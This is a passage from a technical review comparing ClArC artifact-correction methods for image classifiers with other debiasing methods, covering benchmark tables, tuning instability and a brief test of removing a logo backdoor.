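P-ClArC moves every sample straight down to the bottom edge. If only class A has the artifact, as in the original example, the learned boundary is a slanted line that meets the bottom edge between the two classes. The moved samples are then on the correct sides of the boundary, so no fine-tuning is needed.

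In the symmetric case, height alone separates 98% of the samples, so the network can learn an almost level boundary halfway up. Suppose its logit is $0.2s + u - 1$. Projecting every sample to the bottom edge removes the shortcut, but the head still relies on height. A samples get -0.8 and B samples get -1.2, so the network assigns everything to B. Projecting the samples to the top edge instead would put everything in A.

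Fine-tuning can repair this because $u$ is now the same for every sample and only $s$ distinguishes the classes. Raising the bias from -1 to 0 is enough to give A samples +0.2 and B samples -0.2.

Only the layers after the projection may change during this step, for the same reason as in A-ClArC. The artifact still predicts the class for 98% of the training images, so earlier layers could lower the loss by encoding the artifact along a direction that the projection does not remove.

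Freezing those layers does not fully solve the problem. Any part of the artifact that the CAV misses still strongly predicts the class, and fine-tuning on the same biased data can make the head rely on it more.

Delzer and Bender left out A-ClArC because it differs from P-ClArC mainly in the level it sets the artifact to. The choice of which value counts as the artifact is arbitrary for gender or a hospital's colour cast, so they let the hyperparameter search decide in such cases. P-ClArC with reversed labels, then fine-tuned, is close to A-ClArC, although the inserted layer remains in the network. The search may therefore have included something like A-ClArC for these datasets, but the study has no separate results for it.

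### Results with true artifact labels

The study compares the two ClArC variants with three other methods. Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) trains on all the data but gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group. CFKD alters each image until the network's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

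The table gives average group accuracy in percent on the test sets:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 73.9 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 56.3 | 57.5 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 58.2 | 86.6 |
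| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 79.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 83.9 |

On average, DFR gained 4 points, Group DRO 7, P-ClArC 11, RR-ClArC 14 and CFKD 19. RR-ClArC did better than P-ClArC on eight of the nine datasets, in line with the developers' benchmark. P-ClArC and Group DRO were more dependable than RR-ClArC, as both gained on every dataset.

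Even so, the corrected networks often still relied heavily on the artifact. On asymmetric Smiling, P-ClArC classified only 14.3% of the worst group correctly, compared with 65.4% for RR-ClArC. On symmetric Smiling, RR-ClArC reached only 32.6%. Neither variant helped much on Blond, where the artifact is a person's gender. A single direction may not capture gender, which a network may recognize by hair, beard, make-up and face shape.

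The comparison put some of the other methods at a disadvantage. Except on Follicles, DFR had only 32 images for retraining, and these had to come from the network's own training data, although DFR's inventors recommend using separate images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights hardly changed. DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group.

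CFKD, however, received more information than its competitors. Its teacher was a network trained on data without the correlation, and it evaluated four altered versions of each training and validation image. For a dataset of 1,000 images, that makes 4,000 evaluations, compared with 1,000 yes-or-no labels for ClArC. A human expert could replace the teacher, but would have to evaluate every altered image.

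CFKD's results are still informative about ClArC, because Delzer and Bender let CFKD change only the network's last layer. The uncorrected network for symmetric Squares seemed not to use the true signal at all, yet it reached 94.5% with a new last layer, so the features needed for the task were already present. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC scored about 15 points lower on the same network, and missing features can't explain the gap.

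### Artifact labels from SpRAy

The results above assume that someone has labelled every image correctly. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, and obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to plot the heatmaps in two dimensions and outline the clusters by hand, after trying many settings. They also knew which artifact they were looking for, and doubt that a user without this knowledge could have found the same clusters.

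SpRAy sometimes clustered images by features other than the intended artifact. In Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of a few of them, and in Blond, it often grouped them by background colour. These features may be real shortcuts created accidentally by the sampling, but labels for them do not help to correct the intended artifact.

On symmetric Smiling, the labels were worst for the non-smiling faces, where they mattered most. SpRAy marked 30 of these faces as having an opaque watermark, but only six did. A signal-CAV computed from these labels compares a group in which 20% have the artifact with one in which about 1% do. If the errors are random, the artifact's contribution shrinks to about a fifth of its true size, while chance differences between the groups do not shrink in proportion. The labels for the smiling faces were better and would preserve more than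 half of the contribution.

Average group accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | P-ClArC, true labels | P-ClArC, SpRAy | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Follicles | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

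Both methods lost a little over three points on average. RR-ClArC varied more, and on Follicles it ended up below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

But the results for Squares show that differences of this size can arise with almost no label errors. In the symmetric version, SpRAy mislabelled only three of the 1,000 images, yet RR-ClArC's accuracy rose by 7.2 points. In the asymmetric version, SpRAy mislabelled seven, and P-ClArC's accuracy fell by 9.0 points. Many of the smaller differences between methods in this study could therefore be due to chance.

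### Tuning with two counterexamples per group

Most of this instability probably comes from the choice of settings. Both ClArC variants require choosing a layer, a type of CAV and the class used to compute it, and RR-ClArC also requires choosing a penalty strength $\lambda$. Delzer and Bender tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set.

In the symmetric datasets, two of the four validation groups have 98 images each, and the other two have only two images each. Getting one more counterexample right raises the average group accuracy by 12.5 points, as much as getting 49 more images right in the large groups. Ordinary validation accuracy would be more stable, but it would favour models that keep the shortcut.

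Suppose a badly corrected network classifies 30% of all counterexamples correctly. The probability that it gets all four in the validation set right is $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%. But P-ClArC's 13 possible layers, two classes, two types of CAV and three ways of pooling the activations make 156 combinations. If each produced such a network and their results were independent, there would be a 72% chance that at least one got all four right. The real probability is lower because similar settings produce similar networks. A good network that gets 90% of counterexamples right would have a 34% chance of missing at least one of the four, so the search can easily select the bad network instead.

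Group DRO is less exposed to this problem. Delzer and Bender tried five values of its main setting, for which the same calculation gives 4% instead of 72%. CFKD avoids the problem by selecting the model according to how often the teacher agrees that an altered image has really changed class.

Several results fit this explanation. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC did best on the test set when it corrected layer 6, but layer 1 did best on the validation set. On Follicles, the search selected an SVM-CAV and reached 76.6%, while a signal-CAV with otherwise identical settings would have reached 81.1%.

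On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, the model that RR-ClArC selected reached only 57.0%. The model ranked twelfth in validation would have done about as well as the best one with true labels. A good correction was therefore still possible with the inaccurate labels, but it could not be identified using them. If labelling time is limited, it may be best to check the validation images first.

Experience with other datasets is a poor substitute for tuning. The best settings for RR-ClArC differed even between the two versions of the same dataset. For P-ClArC, the best layer on Squares was right after the first convolution, as the developers' rule for simple artifacts predicts. But on Blond, where the artifact is gender, a complex one, the best layers were in the middle of the network and the deepest were among the worst.

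Hyperparameter search also takes a lot of compute for RR-ClArC. Delzer and Bender trained until the validation result stopped improving, which took more than 200 epochs in some cases, compared with at most 25 for P-ClArC. They tried values of $\lambda$ only up to $10^7$, whereas Dreyer and colleagues had chosen larger ones for ResNet-18 on three of four datasets. The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the length of the CAV, so this difference doesn't prove that the range was too narrow.

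### A test with 20 clean samples

Yang and colleagues, at the University of Melbourne and the University of Western Australia, tested ClArC as a baseline for their own method, rank-one editing. This method changes the weights of one layer so that the layer produces the same output for an image with the artifact as for its clean counterpart. The change to the weight matrix is the product of a single column and a single row, hence the name. An attribution method selects the layer.

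They blended a Firefox logo into 50% of the training images of the first class in CIFAR-10 (airplane) and 60% of those in ImageNet (tench), then trained ResNet-18 networks on the data. The number $n$ is how many cleansed samples each method could use for the correction. The table gives accuracy in percent for all classes together, and then for the affected class alone, without and with the logo:

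| Method | CIFAR-10: all | Clean | Logo | ImageNet: all | Clean | Logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 94.00 | 94.42 | 100.00 | 69.04 | 81.25 | 91.66 |
| Fine-tuning, n = 10 | 93.32 | 88.22 | 99.66 | 68.01 | 64.58 | 74.99 |
| Fine-tuning, n = 20 | 93.47 | 88.97 | 99.62 | 68.18 | 64.58 | 74.99 |
| P-ClArC, n = 20 | 88.29 | 16.89 | 17.12 | 66.84 | 8.32 | 10.91 |
| A-ClArC, n = 20 | 92.41 | 76.77 | 79.34 | 67.01 | 75.66 | 82.25 |
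| Editing one fixed layer, n = 1 | 93.19 | 96.65 | 98.88 | 67.64 | 81.25 | 87.50 |
| Editing selected layers, n = 1 | 92.93 | 94.29 | 96.15 | 67.50 | 81.66 | 85.83 |
| Editing selected layers, n = 20 | 93.99 | 94.30 | 94.42 | 68.94 | 81.25 | 83.33 |

A-ClArC narrowed the accuracy gap between images with and without the logo, but lowered accuracy on both. P-ClArC narrowed the gap further, but reduced clean accuracy to 16.89% and 8.32%. Yang and colleagues' own method nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-10 with almost no loss of accuracy.

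Some loss on images with the logo is expected, because the logo helped the network recognize this class, but the loss on clean images is real damage. Part of A-ClArC's loss on clean images may come from fine-tuning with so little data, since ordinary fine-tuning with 20 samples lowered performance even more on ImageNet (by about 17 points, compared with 6 for A-ClArC). On CIFAR-10, however, A-ClArC lost 18 points and ordinary fine-tuning only 5.

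The clean set contains only airplanes, the affected class, so P-ClArC's 77.5-point loss there means that it mostly stopped the network from recognizing airplanes. Airplanes make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so this loss alone should lower overall accuracy by about 7.8 points. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.7 points, which means that the other nine classes improved slightly on average.

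Such a loss would occur if the CAV included the direction that distinguishes airplanes from other classes, which can happen when the clean samples come from other classes. Dreyer and colleagues take both the artifact and the clean samples from the affected class to avoid this. Yang and colleagues do not report which clean images, layer or type of CAV they used for ClArC, or whether they tuned it, so a poor set-up may have caused the loss.

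They also tested the logo as a backdoor by adding it to images from other classes and relabelling those images as the first class. P-ClArC reduced the share of successful attacks from 99.94% to 6.21% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.24% to 8.09% on ImageNet, and A-ClArC did almost as well. Editing with 20 samples reduced the rates to 0.26% and 0.12%. But the attack also fails when a network rarely predicts the first class, so P-ClArC's low rates do not rule out the same damage as before.

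On skin lesion images with naturally occurring coloured patches, A-ClArC reduced the gap between benign images with and without patches from 26 to 5 points, but clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Yang and colleagues report no P-ClArC result for these images.

### Why the results differ from the developers'

Dreyer and colleagues found that P-ClArC caused no loss of overall accuracy for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, but this doesn't contradict the collapse that Yang and colleagues observed. Dreyer and colleagues reported clean accuracy for all 1,000 classes together, so a drop from 81% to 8% on clean tench images would have lowered their average by only 0.07 points. They also found severe losses in some other cases, such as a drop to 19.7% on clean skin lesion images.

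The timing of fine-tuning may explain why P-ClArC never caused such a collapse in the tests by Delzer and Bender. They trained the head after inserting the projection, so it could adapt to the changed activations. Dreyer and colleagues fine-tuned first and projected afterwards.

The number of labelled images also affects the accuracy of the signal-CAV. Suppose a layer has 512 channels with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the artifact shifts activations by a distance of 8. The average of eight artifact images is then off by about $\sqrt{512/8} = 8$, as much as the shift itself. Even if the clean average is known perfectly, the signal-CAV has a cosine of only about 0.7 with the true direction. With 200 images in each group, the cosine is about 0.96. Real channels are correlated, which usually makes the error smaller, but using several hundred images instead of a handful can still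 improve the estimate substantially.

Delzer and Bender attribute poor CAVs to the shortage of counterexamples. This is plausible for the symmetric datasets, but in the asymmetric datasets, one class has 200 training images with the artifact and 200 without it. If poor CAVs were the main problem, both ClArC variants should have removed a larger share of the errors on the asymmetric datasets. RR-ClArC did so on three of the four collections, while P-ClArC removed a smaller share on all four. Poor CAVs are therefore probably only part of the explanation, along with unreliable tuning and an artifact that still predicts the class in the fine-tuning data.

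Being able to add the artifact to an image solves some of these problems. Copies of an image with and without the artifact give a much better CAV, and pasting the artifact onto validation images of the other class provides as many counterexamples as tuning needs. Yang and colleagues had such pairs, since their method requires them. Repeating their P-ClArC test with a CAV computed from pairs of airplane images would show whether the collapse comes from the projection or from a badly estimated direction.
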